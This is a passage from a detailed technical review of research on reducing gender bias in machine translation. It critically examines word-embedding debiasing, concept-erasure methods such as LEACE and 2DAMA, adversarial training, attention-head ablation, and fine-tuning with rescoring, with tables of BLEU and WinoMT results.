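The abstract's "gains up to one BLEU point" refers to the last row, where GN-GloVe in both places scored 0.96 points above the baseline. Plain GloVe in both places, which is not debiased, scored 0.84 points above it, so debiasing could explain only the remaining 0.12 points. By the earlier estimate for this news test, 0.12 points corresponds to about 70 corrected words. The researchers did not report whether GN-GloVe corrected the gender of any words in the test.

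In the other five comparisons, the debiased vectors scored lower than plain GloVe in the same place, by between 0.05 points (hard-debiased vectors in the encoder) and 1.09 points (GN-GloVe in the encoder). Averaged over all six comparisons, debiasing lowered BLEU by about 0.3 points. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà conclude that BLEU is "slightly better for the debiased models", but only one of the six debiased systems scored higher than its plain GloVe counterpart. Five of the six scored higher than the baseline, while GN-GloVe in the encoder scored 0.66 points lower.

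Even the gain from plain GloVe is a little surprising. In *How Do Source-side Monolingual Word Embeddings Impact Neural Machine Translation?*, Ding and Duh (2018) found that pre-trained vectors help especially when there are few translated sentences to learn from or extra text in one language. Here, the systems had more than 16 million sentence pairs and the vectors came from the same texts, so neither condition applied. The researchers cite *When and Why are Pre-trained Word Embeddings Useful for Neural Machine Translation?* (2018) in support of their gain, but that paper was also mainly concerned with languages that have little training data.

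Some of the differences in BLEU could be due to chance. Two training runs with identical settings usually give slightly different scores because they start from different random weights, and Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report no repeat runs or significance tests. The scores also show little pattern. Using vectors in both places instead of one raised BLEU for plain GloVe and GN-GloVe but lowered it for hard-debiased vectors.

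BLEU scores also don't show which systems get gender right. The system with plain GloVe in the encoder had the fourth-highest BLEU score of the ten, although it wrote *amiga* after "her" only 2.6% of the time and never after "Mary". The system with GN-GloVe in both the encoder and decoder had the highest BLEU score but wrote *amiga* after "Mary" only 56.4% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the baseline. The system with hard-debiased vectors in both wrote *amiga* after "Mary" 100% of the time but had the third-lowest BLEU score.

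Across the ten systems, the correlation between BLEU and the share of *amiga* is −0.06 after "her" and 0.26 after "Mary". Neither is statistically significant, since with ten systems a correlation would have to be above about 0.63. Weak correlations are to be expected if wrong genders have little effect on the score for a whole news test. A BLEU score for the occupation sentences would have been more informative, because they all test the gender of "friend". The researchers had Spanish versions of these sentences but reported BLEU only for the news.

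### The baseline already followed "her"

The baseline, trained on ordinary text with no debiasing, wrote *amiga* 99.8% of the time, although the hypothesis predicts that it would often fail to use the cue "her". Debiasing could raise that figure by at most 0.2 percentage points. In the two-number model from the previous section, the baseline may well have had a masculine prior, but the cue from "her" was strong enough to outweigh it.

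There was more room for improvement with "Mary". Hard-debiased vectors in both places raised the share of *amiga* from 69.5% to 100%. This must be the improvement of "30 percentage points" that Escudé Font and Costa-jussà mention, because no other column has room for a gain that large. Plain GloVe vectors in both places reached 90%, so they achieved about two thirds of this gain without debiasing. Four of the six debiased systems did worse on "Mary" than the baseline.

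The best evidence for debiasing comes from two systems, one with hard-debiased vectors only in the encoder and one with them in both the encoder and decoder. Both got at least 99.5% right with each of the four cues, and their BLEU scores were 0.38 and 0.17 points above the baseline, respectively. The encoder-only result is what we would hope to see from a method that weakens the gender prior but keeps the cue in the sentence.

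The same method failed in the decoder, where the share of *amiga* after "her" was 12%, compared with 95% for plain GloVe. The system with hard-debiased vectors in both the encoder and the decoder started from the same kind of decoder vectors but got 99.9%. Gaps in the Spanish list of gendered words could explain the 12% only if training repaired the damage in the second system and not in the first.

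Even stranger, the system with plain GloVe vectors in the encoder almost completely failed to use "her", although nobody had removed gender information from those vectors. The hypothesis doesn't explain this, since the baseline was also undebiased and made almost no errors.

### One template and one scored word

The percentages may jump between almost 0 and 100 because the test uses a single template. The thousand sentences with "her" differ only in the occupation. If the cue from "her" and a masculine prior for "friend" nearly cancel out in some system, a small change to either could flip the gender in almost all the sentences at once. Two systems that score 2.6% and 100% may therefore differ much less than their scores do, and a thousand such sentences are much weaker evidence than a thousand varied ones.

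The test also doesn't show whether the errors come from occupational stereotypes. A stereotyped system should write *amigo* for mechanics and *amiga* for nurses. With plain GloVe vectors in the encoder, the system wrote *amigo* in 97.4% of the sentences with "her", across a very wide range of occupations. This looks more like a general preference for the masculine form of "friend" than like stereotyping by job. A breakdown by occupation would have helped, particularly for the baseline's errors after "Mary", but the researchers give only the overall percentages.

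Escudé Font and Costa-jussà measure bias by the share of correct genders, so the system with the most correct translations counts as the most neutral. This makes the hypothesis that neutral systems translate gender correctly true by definition. Testing it requires a separate measure of neutrality. For example, the researchers could have translated "My friend works as a nurse" and "My friend works as a mechanic" without the first clause of the test sentence, to measure which gender each system produces by default.

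Training kept updating the vectors, so the researchers could also have measured how much gender information the vectors contained afterward. Without that measurement, it is unclear whether the hard-debiased systems did well because they stayed neutral, or whether they relearned the stereotypes and followed the cue anyway. Freezing the vectors during training would have removed some of this uncertainty.

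The difference between "her" and "Mary" may arise because a Spanish translation of the sentence with "her" begins *La conozco*, so the decoder has already written a feminine word before it translates "friend". *Conozco a Mary* contains no such word, so the system has to infer the gender from the name. The researchers write that they used Spanish names to reduce ambiguity, but their sample sentences and results use "Mary" and "John".

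A system can translate "her" correctly and still make the friend male. The paper prints every system's translation of two sentences, one about a refrigeration mechanic and one about a mine shuttle car operator. All twenty translations begin with *La conozco*, but four continue with the masculine *mi amigo*, failing to connect the pronoun with the friend. This error is less clear-cut than it would be in a sentence like "She is my friend", because the English could, with some effort, refer to two different people.

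Sixteen of the twenty translations contain *amiga* and count as correct. In only two of those sixteen is the occupation also feminine. Most of the rest are like *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico de refrigeración*, where the friend is a woman and the mechanic is masculine. The score also ignores whether the occupation makes sense. Hard-debiased vectors in the encoder produced *mi amiga trabaja como mine de minas* for the mine shuttle car operator, which counts as correct. (Plain GloVe in the encoder gave her a job on the space shuttle, but also made her an *amigo*, so that one counts as an error.)

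Both feminine occupations, *mecánica* and *operadora*, came from the system with GN-GloVe in both places. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà write that this system was better at the gender of occupations, also citing criminal investigators and heating mechanics. This advantage could be important because WinoMT scores the occupation word, and the system also has the highest BLEU score. But they give no percentages for occupations, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or whether it extended beyond a few technical jobs.

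### A conflict between the examples and the percentages

One of the printed translations contradicts the table of percentages. The table gives 100.0% *amiga* after "her" for hard-debiased vectors in the encoder, but the same system's translation of the refrigeration mechanic sentence has *mi amigo*. A single error in about a thousand sentences should have lowered the figure to 99.9%.

The two encoder lines in this example may be swapped. The line for plain GloVe in the encoder has *mi amiga*, which that system wrote only 2.6% of the time, and swapping the lines would make both typical. An error in the table of percentages is less likely, because the table agrees with the mine shuttle example, where plain GloVe in the encoder has *amigo* and the hard-debiased version has *amiga*. This is a guess, and one sentence hardly affects the results, but these two systems show the largest contrast in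 the experiment, and readers have to trust that their labels are correct.

### What the researchers claimed and how others cited it

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà make cautious claims in much of the paper. They call their gender analysis qualitative, say that the BLEU values "do not differ much", and report better gender accuracy only "for some settings". Their claims are stronger in the conclusion, where they write that they verified their hypothesis and that debiasing equalises the translation while keeping its quality.

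The data support the claim about quality reasonably well, if "keeping" quality means that BLEU fell by no more than 0.66 points and usually rose a little. They also support the claim that two of the debiased systems used the name "Mary" better than the baseline. They do not show that debiasing raises BLEU, because plain GloVe accounts for most of the gain. The hypothesis about context remains untested, and the baseline's 99.8% is evidence against its first half.

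Later papers have drawn different conclusions from the study. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) credits it with a "huge improvement" on the occupation sentences and an improvement of one BLEU point, and attributes both to debiased vectors. "Huge improvement" fairly describes the "Mary" column for two of the systems, but it leaves out the four that got worse. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, cites the study as evidence that debiasing vectors has a "limited impact" on translations. She adds that such methods still give the user only one translation when the gender is unknown.

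*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the researchers noticed different translations of "friend" in the opening example's nurse and doctor sentences. The original paper uses these sentences to illustrate what a biased system would do, and it names no system that produced the translations. The baseline's results on the similar sentences with "her" suggest that it would seldom have made this mistake, at least with that template.

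Researchers who worked on the problem tended to describe the study more narrowly. Stanovsky and colleagues counted it among the small-scale qualitative studies that preceded WinoMT. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) mentions improvements "on some examples". Saunders and Byrne accepted that performance had improved on the occupation sentences but pointed out that each has only one profession and one pronoun, whereas a WinoMT sentence has two people to choose between. They also objected that the method requires training a whole system from scratch.

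*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* made a similar criticism in 2024, describing the test sentences as "simple synthetic data". The paper tested hard-debiasing on the anti-stereotypical sentences of WinoMT and found that it helped only when applied to the encoder's input. In the 2019 experiment, hard-debiasing had also worked when applied to the encoder's input alone.

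## Experiments that erase gender from trained models

In the 2019 experiment, a difference between two systems could come from debiasing, from stereotypes relearned in training or from chance. Editing a finished model avoids most of this problem because researchers translate the same sentences before and after the edit, with no training in between, so the edit must have caused any change in the output. It is harder to show why the output changed. The model may start using *die Ärztin* for a female doctor because its masculine prior is weaker, or because the edit favours feminine words in general.

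### Three methods in one finished system

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* tested three methods of removing gender from OPUS-MT, a freely available encoder–decoder system, in translation from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. Hard-debiasing subtracts a gender direction built from word pairs, while INLP and LEACE remove the information that lets a linear classifier predict gender.

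The experiments applied each method to three tables of vectors. The encoder input table contains vectors for the source words, and the decoder input table contains vectors for the words of the translation produced so far. The decoder output table contains a vector for every possible next word, which the system compares with its current state to score that word.

The researchers also varied which vectors they altered. Translation systems split less common words into pieces, or tokens, so the name of an occupation may have one vector or several. The researchers tried altering the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, for all the tokens that make up occupation names, and for only the occupations that are a single token.

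Altering every token garbled the translations, probably because the rest of the network had learned to work with the original vectors and could not adjust to the new ones. In 2019, the network could adjust because it was trained after the debiasing. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the other two options on WinoMT's 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Vectors altered | German | Hebrew | Russian |
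|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All tokens of occupation names | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Single-token occupations only | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |

The gains in the last row correspond to about 67 sentences in German, 44 in Hebrew and 3 in Russian. They are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the test sentences themselves to choose the best combination of method and table for each language. The researchers conclude that altering only single-token occupations works best, but outside German, that option beat the alternative by only two or three sentences.

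They suggest that Russian gained so little because only 59% of its occupation names are single tokens, compared with 65% in Hebrew and 83% in German. The gains follow the same order, but Hebrew is much closer to Russian in its share of single-token names than in its gain.

### Why the place of the edit matters

The same method could raise accuracy in one table and lower it in another. Accuracies are averaged over the three languages, and the unedited system scored 48.1.

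| Method | Encoder input | Decoder input | Decoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-debiasing | 49.6 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| INLP | 43.2 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| LEACE | 43.4 | 53.8 | 53.8 |

The researchers argue that INLP and LEACE work best after all the non-linear layers because both methods are linear. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, not the six layers of attention that process the vectors after an edit at the encoder input, which may be why editing there worked poorly. At the decoder output, the edited vectors determine the scores directly. However, LEACE did equally well at the decoder input, before all the decoder's layers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

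The gain at the decoder output is surprising. If LEACE makes the vectors of *Arzt* and *Ärztin* more alike, it should weaken the cue as well as the prior, since both affect the choice between those two words. Perhaps the articles *der* and *die* preserve the cue, since they are not occupation names and keep their original vectors. The researchers did not test this.

The size of LEACE's gain is also in doubt. The paper reports an average of 53.8 for LEACE, but the best results for the three languages average (61.9 + 48.4 + 41.2)/3 = 50.5, and no single method should be able to average more than that. The significance tests by method cover only hard-debiasing and INLP, so the researchers may have added LEACE late and not updated the results by language. If so, LEACE may have gained more than those results suggest, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

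### BLEU costs and 184 changed translations

The researchers measured BLEU on news for German and Russian and on TED talks for Hebrew. Hard-debiasing and LEACE lowered it slightly. INLP improved gender accuracy but lowered BLEU more. This fits the theory, because INLP usually removes many more dimensions than LEACE and is more likely to remove information needed for translation. The small losses for the other two methods are weak evidence that they are harmless, because the edits changed only the vectors of occupations, and most words in a news text are not occupations.

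The researchers read the 184 Hebrew translations, out of 1,584, that changed after hard-debiasing of the encoder input. In 32% of them, the change corrected the gender of the person the pronoun refers to, and in 3% it made a correct gender wrong. The other 65% changed in ways that did not affect that person's gender. Overall, there were about 59 corrections and 6 new errors, a net gain of 3.4 percentage points on the whole test.

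The edit moved translations away from the stereotype. It made ten corrections for every new error, whereas random changes of gender would have spoiled nearly as many translations as they fixed, because the original system already had 45.6% of the genders right.

But every sentence in this test is anti-stereotypical, so any move away from the stereotype counts as a correction, even if the system ignored the pronoun. Testing stereotypical sentences as well would help. If the edit only weakened the prior, the system would still translate female nurses as feminine, but if the edit pushed nurses towards the masculine, the system would translate some of them as men.

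One of the changed translations shows that the edit also affected people whose gender the sentence doesn't indicate. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the salesperson's gender stayed the same, but the auditor changed from masculine to feminine. WinoMT takes "she" to be the salesperson, so the English doesn't give the auditor's gender, and the change is neither an error nor a better use of the pronoun.

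### Dual debiasing and its theorem

The methods described so far use a single gender label, so they can't distinguish a stereotype from a fact. 2DAMA, a method by Limisiewicz and colleagues, uses two labels, *Z_b* for the stereotype to erase and *Z_f* for the factual gender to keep. To estimate both, they gave a language model 2,409 prompts about stereotyped occupations, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and 286 prompts with words like "king" and "queen". They then changed the weights of some of the model's middle and upper layers.

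Their theorem states when ordinary LEACE would be enough. Let *X* be the model's internal vector and *P* the LEACE transformation that erases the stereotype, so that Cov(*PX*, *Z_b*) = 0. Under two assumptions,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(PX,Z_f)=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_f)$$

which means that the erasure leaves the linear signal of factual gender untouched. The first assumption is that *Z_b* and *Z_f* are independent once *X* is known. The second is that they covary with *X* along directions at right angles to each other.

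The second assumption is too weak as stated. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that the directions must be at right angles after LEACE's whitening step. The proof for 2DAMA covers rotations, but whitening can also stretch the data and change the angles.

The earlier LEACE example with two correlated numbers shows the difference. Suppose the stereotype covaries only with the first number and factual gender only with the second, so the two directions are at right angles. LEACE replaces the first number with half of the second. This changes the covariance with factual gender from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), so a layer that uses the first number now receives information about factual gender that the number didn't carry before.

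Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model, so they don't rely on the theorem in practice. They split the relevant part of the whitened space into separate dimensions and compare how strongly each one covaries with the stereotype and with factual gender. They then use a threshold *t* to choose which dimensions to keep. With *t* = 0.05, they keep a dimension only if its link to the stereotype is less than 5% as strong as its link to factual gender. A higher threshold preserves more of both signals.

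In the language model Llama 2 13B, this method kept 12 to 22 dimensions in each edited layer and erased 304 to 782. It removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54 to 69% of that with factual gender. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread thinly over hundreds, including many that also carried factual gender.

### How much factual gender survives in English

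To see how the edits changed the model's predictions, the researchers used occupations that they had held out. People had scored each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype (*x_s*) and once for factual gender (*x_f*). The researchers then fitted

$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

where *a_s* measures the influence of the stereotype and *a_f* that of factual gender. "Plain erasure" in the table is their version of LEACE for weights, without the protection for factual gender. The last column is calculated from their figures.

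| Model | Version | *a_s* | *a_f* | *a_s / a_f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.75 |
| | Plain erasure | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.69 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.76 |
| | Plain erasure | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.79 |
| | Plain erasure | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.54 |
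| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.67 |

In Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA kept more factual gender than plain erasure (0.209 compared with 0.157), but still lost over a third of the original 0.333. It also left more of the stereotype than plain erasure did. In the two-number model of a prior and a cue, a wrong gender becomes right only if the prior shrinks proportionally more than the cue. Judged roughly by the ratio of cue to prior, 2DAMA was better than plain erasure on Llama 2 13B, about equal on Llama 2 7B and clearly worse on Llama 3 8B.

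Factual gender in this test means the gender of a word like "waitress". Translation more often depends on the gender of a pronoun that refers to another word, such as "she" for "the doctor". A model could keep "waitress" feminine and still fail to connect "she" with the doctor.

Holstege and colleagues proposed SPLICE, a method that erases one signal and exactly preserves the covariance with another, as long as the two don't share a direction. In the two-number example, SPLICE sets the first number to zero, which changes the vectors more than LEACE does but leaves the covariance with factual gender at (0, 1).

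Researchers applied two erasure methods, LEACE and SPLICE, to the last layer of Llama 3 8B and measured how much a word's factual and stereotype scores change the odds of "he" over "she". A one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds by 19.0 in the original model, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. For the stereotype score, the factor was 4.0 originally, 0.88 after LEACE and 0.82 after SPLICE. A factor of 1 would mean no influence, so both methods slightly reversed the stereotype.

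These results suggest that erasure can be more selective than LEACE, at least in the last layer and in English. Holstege and colleagues found that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they did not test translation. They also proved that SPLICE's advantage disappears if a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because LEACE and SPLICE then give identical predictions. SPLICE's selectivity is therefore most useful when the model stays frozen.

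### Dual debiasing in translation

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 adapted for translation. They used prompts in which the model had to choose a gendered word, such as German *der* or *die* before an occupation. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters. Higher scores are better on both. These are the results for translation from English.

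| Language | Version | COMET | chrF | ΔS | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 86.7 | 58.1 | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| | Plain erasure | 85.3 | 55.4 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 85.1 | 54.8 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| Czech | Original | 89.7 | 53.8 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| | Plain erasure | 88.6 | 50.1 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
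| | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 88.8 | 50.4 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Every edit reduced ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases, but in Czech every edit also widened ΔG, the gap between masculine and feminine cases. A system that starts translating more people as masculine would show this pattern. Limisiewicz and colleagues don't report accuracy for these tests, so it is unclear how much of the Czech improvement comes from better use of the pronoun.

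The German result with *t* = 0.05 is more convincing, because ΔS fell by eight points and ΔG hardly moved. On BUG, a test set of naturally occurring sentences, ΔS also fell from 7.8 to 4.4 and ΔG from 32.5 to 27.8. The size of the effect on WinoMT is less certain, because another table in the paper gives a ΔS of 14.4 for what seems to be the same setting. With *t* = 1, ΔG fell to −10.1, which means the system was better on women than on men and further from equality than before the edit.

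When the model translated from English, chrF fell by 2.7 to 3.9 points, though Limisiewicz and colleagues regard the loss of quality as minor. From German and Czech into English, it fell by half a point at most, so the edit mostly harmed the model's output in gendered languages. This could be because German uses *der* and *die* for tables and lamps as well as for people, so an edit fitted to the choice between them may disturb ordinary grammar.

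The language of the prompts also made a large difference. Editing with English prompts lowered the German ΔS only from 30.5 to 28.5, so it seems that most of the stereotype that affects German articles can't be located with English pronoun prompts. German prompts lowered ΔS even for Russian, from 10.2 to 4.0, but they also raised the Russian ΔG from 25.7 to 31.3, which again could mean more masculine translations.

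### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to let the model learn what to remove. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, Fleisig and Fellbaum fine-tuned T5, a general-purpose encoder–decoder model, together with a second network, the adversary. The adversary tries to predict gender from the translation model's output representation, and the translation model learns to make this difficult. Let *g_P* be the gradient of the translation loss, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises this loss fastest, and let *g_A* be the same for the adversary's loss. Each training step moves the weights against

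$$g_P-\frac{g_P\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A-\alpha\,g_A$$

The first term improves the translation. The second removes the part of that improvement that would affect the adversary's success. The third makes the adversary's predictions worse, and *α* sets how strongly it does so.

The adversary was trained to predict either the sentence's position along a gender direction or a simple code for the pronouns in it. Both versions aim for demographic parity, which means the output should be independent of gender. This is an odd goal for translation, because a correct German sentence about a female doctor has to differ from one about a male doctor. The translation loss works against this goal, so the method relies on a balance between the translation and adversarial losses. Fleisig and Fellbaum mention an alternative that would give the adversary the reference translation, so that training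 would penalise only gender information the correct translation doesn't contain.

| Language | Version | BLEU | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Baseline | 30.7 | 53.5 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| | Gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| | Pronoun code | 33.0 | 62.9 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| German | Baseline | 28.4 | 53.7 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| | Gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
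| | Pronoun code | 29.9 | 78.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 25 points, much more than after editing OPUS-MT, although the tests differ because T5 also translated the stereotypical sentences. ΔG fell at the same time, so this time the models must have made better use of the pronouns, but it is less clear that the adversary was responsible.

Fleisig and Fellbaum fine-tuned T5 on 100,000 sentence pairs with gendered pronouns, which they masked in the English. If the baseline had the same training, as the description suggests, it learned to choose genders without seeing "he" or "she". The baseline's accuracy of 53 to 54% is close to what a system can achieve by ignoring the pronoun. The adversary may therefore have prevented some of the harm from masking, instead of correcting a bias that T5 already had. Testing T5 before fine-tuning would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

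BLEU rose in three of the four comparisons, by up to 3.1 points. More accurate gender translation can't explain an increase that large. By the earlier estimate, a 3.1-point gain would require correcting about three words in every five sentences, and the BLEU test used random sentences, most of which presumably had no gendered pronoun. Fleisig and Fellbaum suggest that the adversary may reduce overfitting. The amount of training may also have contributed, because the German baseline was trained on the data three times and the debiased versions twice.

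One of their examples also shows how a translation can score better on WinoMT and still lose meaning. The debiased model translated "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" as *La développeure a contesté la conception*. This makes the developer a woman, as required, but it has her disputing the design and leaves out the designer.

### Switching off neurons and attention heads

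Studies from 2026 investigate whether a model handles stereotypes and factual gender in separate parts. If it uses the same parts for both, erasing one will tend to damage the other.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) found a large overlap between the connections that two English language models use for gender stereotypes and those they use for gender given in the sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the connections that assign a gender to stereotyped words like "nurse" were enough on their own to recover the model's full performance on sentences where a pronoun gives the gender, such as "She identifies as".

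They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer in factual sentences also fell, from 91% to 80%.

The edit looks even worse when the two genders are compared directly, because much of the probability lost by the stereotypical answer went to neutral words like "they" and "person". On average, the stereotypical gender was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before the edit and still 2.0 times as likely after it. In factual sentences, the correct gender was 12.8 times as likely before the edit and 6.5 times as likely after it. Switching off "stereotype neurons" weakened factual gender more than the stereotype, and a test with only stereotypical sentences would not have revealed this. Veloso and Schütze did not study translation, and they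 leave open whether the overlap is as strong in languages with grammatical gender.

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues tested the opposite intervention by removing the cue. Each layer of a translation model has several attention heads, which pass information between words. The researchers ranked the heads by how much they attend to "he" or "she" when the model writes the occupation's article and noun, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. They used only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly with both pronouns. The table shows how often the model's preferred Italian article then changed to the wrong gender.

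| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine to masculine (%) | Masculine to feminine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3 | 9.5 |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

French and Spanish gave similar results, and switching off up to 20 random heads had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that the chosen heads help these models use the pronoun. It also confirms that erasing gender deep inside a model is risky, because the erasure could remove the information these heads pass along.

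The asymmetry alone doesn't show that the heads are particularly responsive to feminine cues, as Manna and colleagues describe them. In the two-number model, removing only the cue leaves the masculine prior, so female doctors are translated as masculine and male doctors stay masculine, even if the cue was equally strong for both. As the researchers acknowledge, masculine cues could also travel by indirect paths, which the study would have missed because it selected heads by their direct attention to the pronoun.

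Their results also suggest a way to reduce errors without erasing the prior. TowerPlus builds on the general language model Gemma 2, which got both members of an Italian he/she pair right only 10.2% of the time. After training for translation, TowerPlus got 64.3% of the pairs right, although its masculine preference without a cue rose slightly, from 85.7% to 89.1%. Manna and colleagues propose targeting the heads to reduce bias, but so far they have only switched them off. Nobody knows yet whether strengthening the heads would correct the remaining pairs.

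## Experiments that add gender labels or gender-balanced sentences

Erasure is meant to weaken the model's prior about gender without removing its ability to use gender cues in the sentence. Other researchers have instead given the model more information about gender. Some train it further on sentences in which only the pronoun indicates a person's gender, and others add a label such as "female" to mentions of a person in the source text. These methods raised accuracy on WinoMT much more than editing OPUS-MT did. However, some of the gain came from a shortcut that WinoMT can't detect, and a label helps only if it is correct.

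### 388 sentences about finished work

Saunders and Byrne adapted a finished translation system to gender-balanced text in the way one might adapt it to a new subject area, such as law. They wrote two sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The trainer finished his work" and "The trainer finished her work". The German translations use *der Trainer* for the first and *die Trainerin* for the second. Training the system on these 388 sentences took minutes on one graphics processor.

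The two-number model shows why such pairs might help. With a prior of −2.0 for "doctor" and a cue of 1.5, the probability of the feminine form is 0.38 after "her" and 0.03 after "his". Training changes both numbers in proportion to the error in each sentence. The "her" sentence, with an error of 0.62, moves the prior towards the feminine and strengthens the cue. The "his" sentence, with an error of 0.03, moves the prior slightly back but also strengthens the cue. Together, they move the prior towards zero in proportion to 0.59 and strengthen the cue in proportion to 0.65, whereas erasure can at best leave the cue unchanged.

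The table shows the English–German results. The BLEU scores are for news text, and the last column is the ratio of masculine to feminine translations on WinoMT, which should be close to 1.

| Version | BLEU | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | Masculine : feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.7 | 60.1 | 18.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned to convergence | 36.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
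| Fine-tuned with regularisation | 42.2 | 74.2 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Baseline output, rescored by the converged model | 42.5 | 81.7 | −2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

For the second row, Saunders and Byrne stopped training when BLEU on a separate validation set had fallen by 5%. For the third, they continued until the model had learned the 388 sentences about as well as it could. Accuracy rose by another 7 points, but BLEU ended up 6.2 points below the baseline. The model was losing its general ability to translate, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, as might be expected after training only on short sentences about finished work. Wrong genders can't explain a loss that large, because by the earlier estimate it would take more than 2,000 of them in 3,000 news sentences.

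The model might also have learned the feminine forms of particular occupations without getting better at using pronouns. To check this, the researchers removed every occupation that occurs in WinoMT and added sentences like "The tall woman finished her work" in their place. Accuracy in German still rose to 71.2%, with about three fifths of the original gain remaining. About three quarters of the gain remained in Spanish but only just over a third in Hebrew, so vocabulary may account for much of the Hebrew improvement.

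### Regularisation and rescoring

One remedy for forgetting is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that ordinary translation depends on most. Training minimises

$$L'(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{B})^2$$

where *L* is the loss on the new sentences, *θⱼ* is a weight and *θⱼᴮ* is its value in the original model. *Fⱼ*, the Fisher information, estimates how quickly the model's loss on its original data rises when that weight changes, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one weight has an *F* of 10 and another an *F* of 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds 2.5*λ* to the loss and moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.025*λ*, so training mostly changes the second.

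In German, this limited the BLEU loss to half a point but also reduced the gain in accuracy. Perhaps the penalty also preserves some of the bias toward masculine forms, since *F* comes from the same data that caused this bias.

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish–English sentence pairs and estimated *F* from general instruction data. The model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 1.7 points with the penalty and 11.0 points without it, but the penalty hardly helped the model keep following instructions about grammatical gender. Of the methods they tested on this model, only adding examples of that task to the training data preserved this ability, and the benefit didn't carry over to prompts worded differently.

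The other remedy, rescoring, uses both the original and the fine-tuned model. The baseline first translates the sentence. A program then lists every version of this translation that differs only in the gender of its words, and the fine-tuned model chooses the most probable one:

$$y_{LR}=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal P(y_B)}\;p_{DB}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the English sentence, *y_B* is the baseline's translation, *𝒫(y_B)* is the list of versions and *p_DB* is the probability under the fine-tuned model. If the baseline outputs *der Arzt*, the list contains *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*. It also contains the ungrammatical *der Ärztin* and *die Arzt*, which should get low probabilities.

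Rescoring almost eliminates the BLEU loss because the fine-tuned model no longer determines the vocabulary or word order, which forgetting harms most. Few words in a news text change with a person's gender, so the output stays almost the same. The remaining loss of 0.2 points corresponds to roughly a hundred wrong words in 3,000 sentences. Because so few words depend on gender, a steady BLEU score is evidence only that the rest of the translation has not become worse.

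Rescoring cannot help if the baseline mistranslated the occupation itself, because the list then contains no form of the right word. This may explain why rescoring preserved 86% of the converged model's accuracy gain in German and 82% in Spanish but only 59% in Hebrew, where the baseline was trained on just 185,000 sentence pairs.

Saunders and Byrne also rescored translations by four commercial systems, which required only the systems' output. The systems' accuracy in German had ranged from 48.6% to 74.1%, and after rescoring it ranged from 78.4% to 82.0%. The narrower range suggests that the rescoring model determined most of the genders in the translations.

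### Why gender-swapped training data helped less

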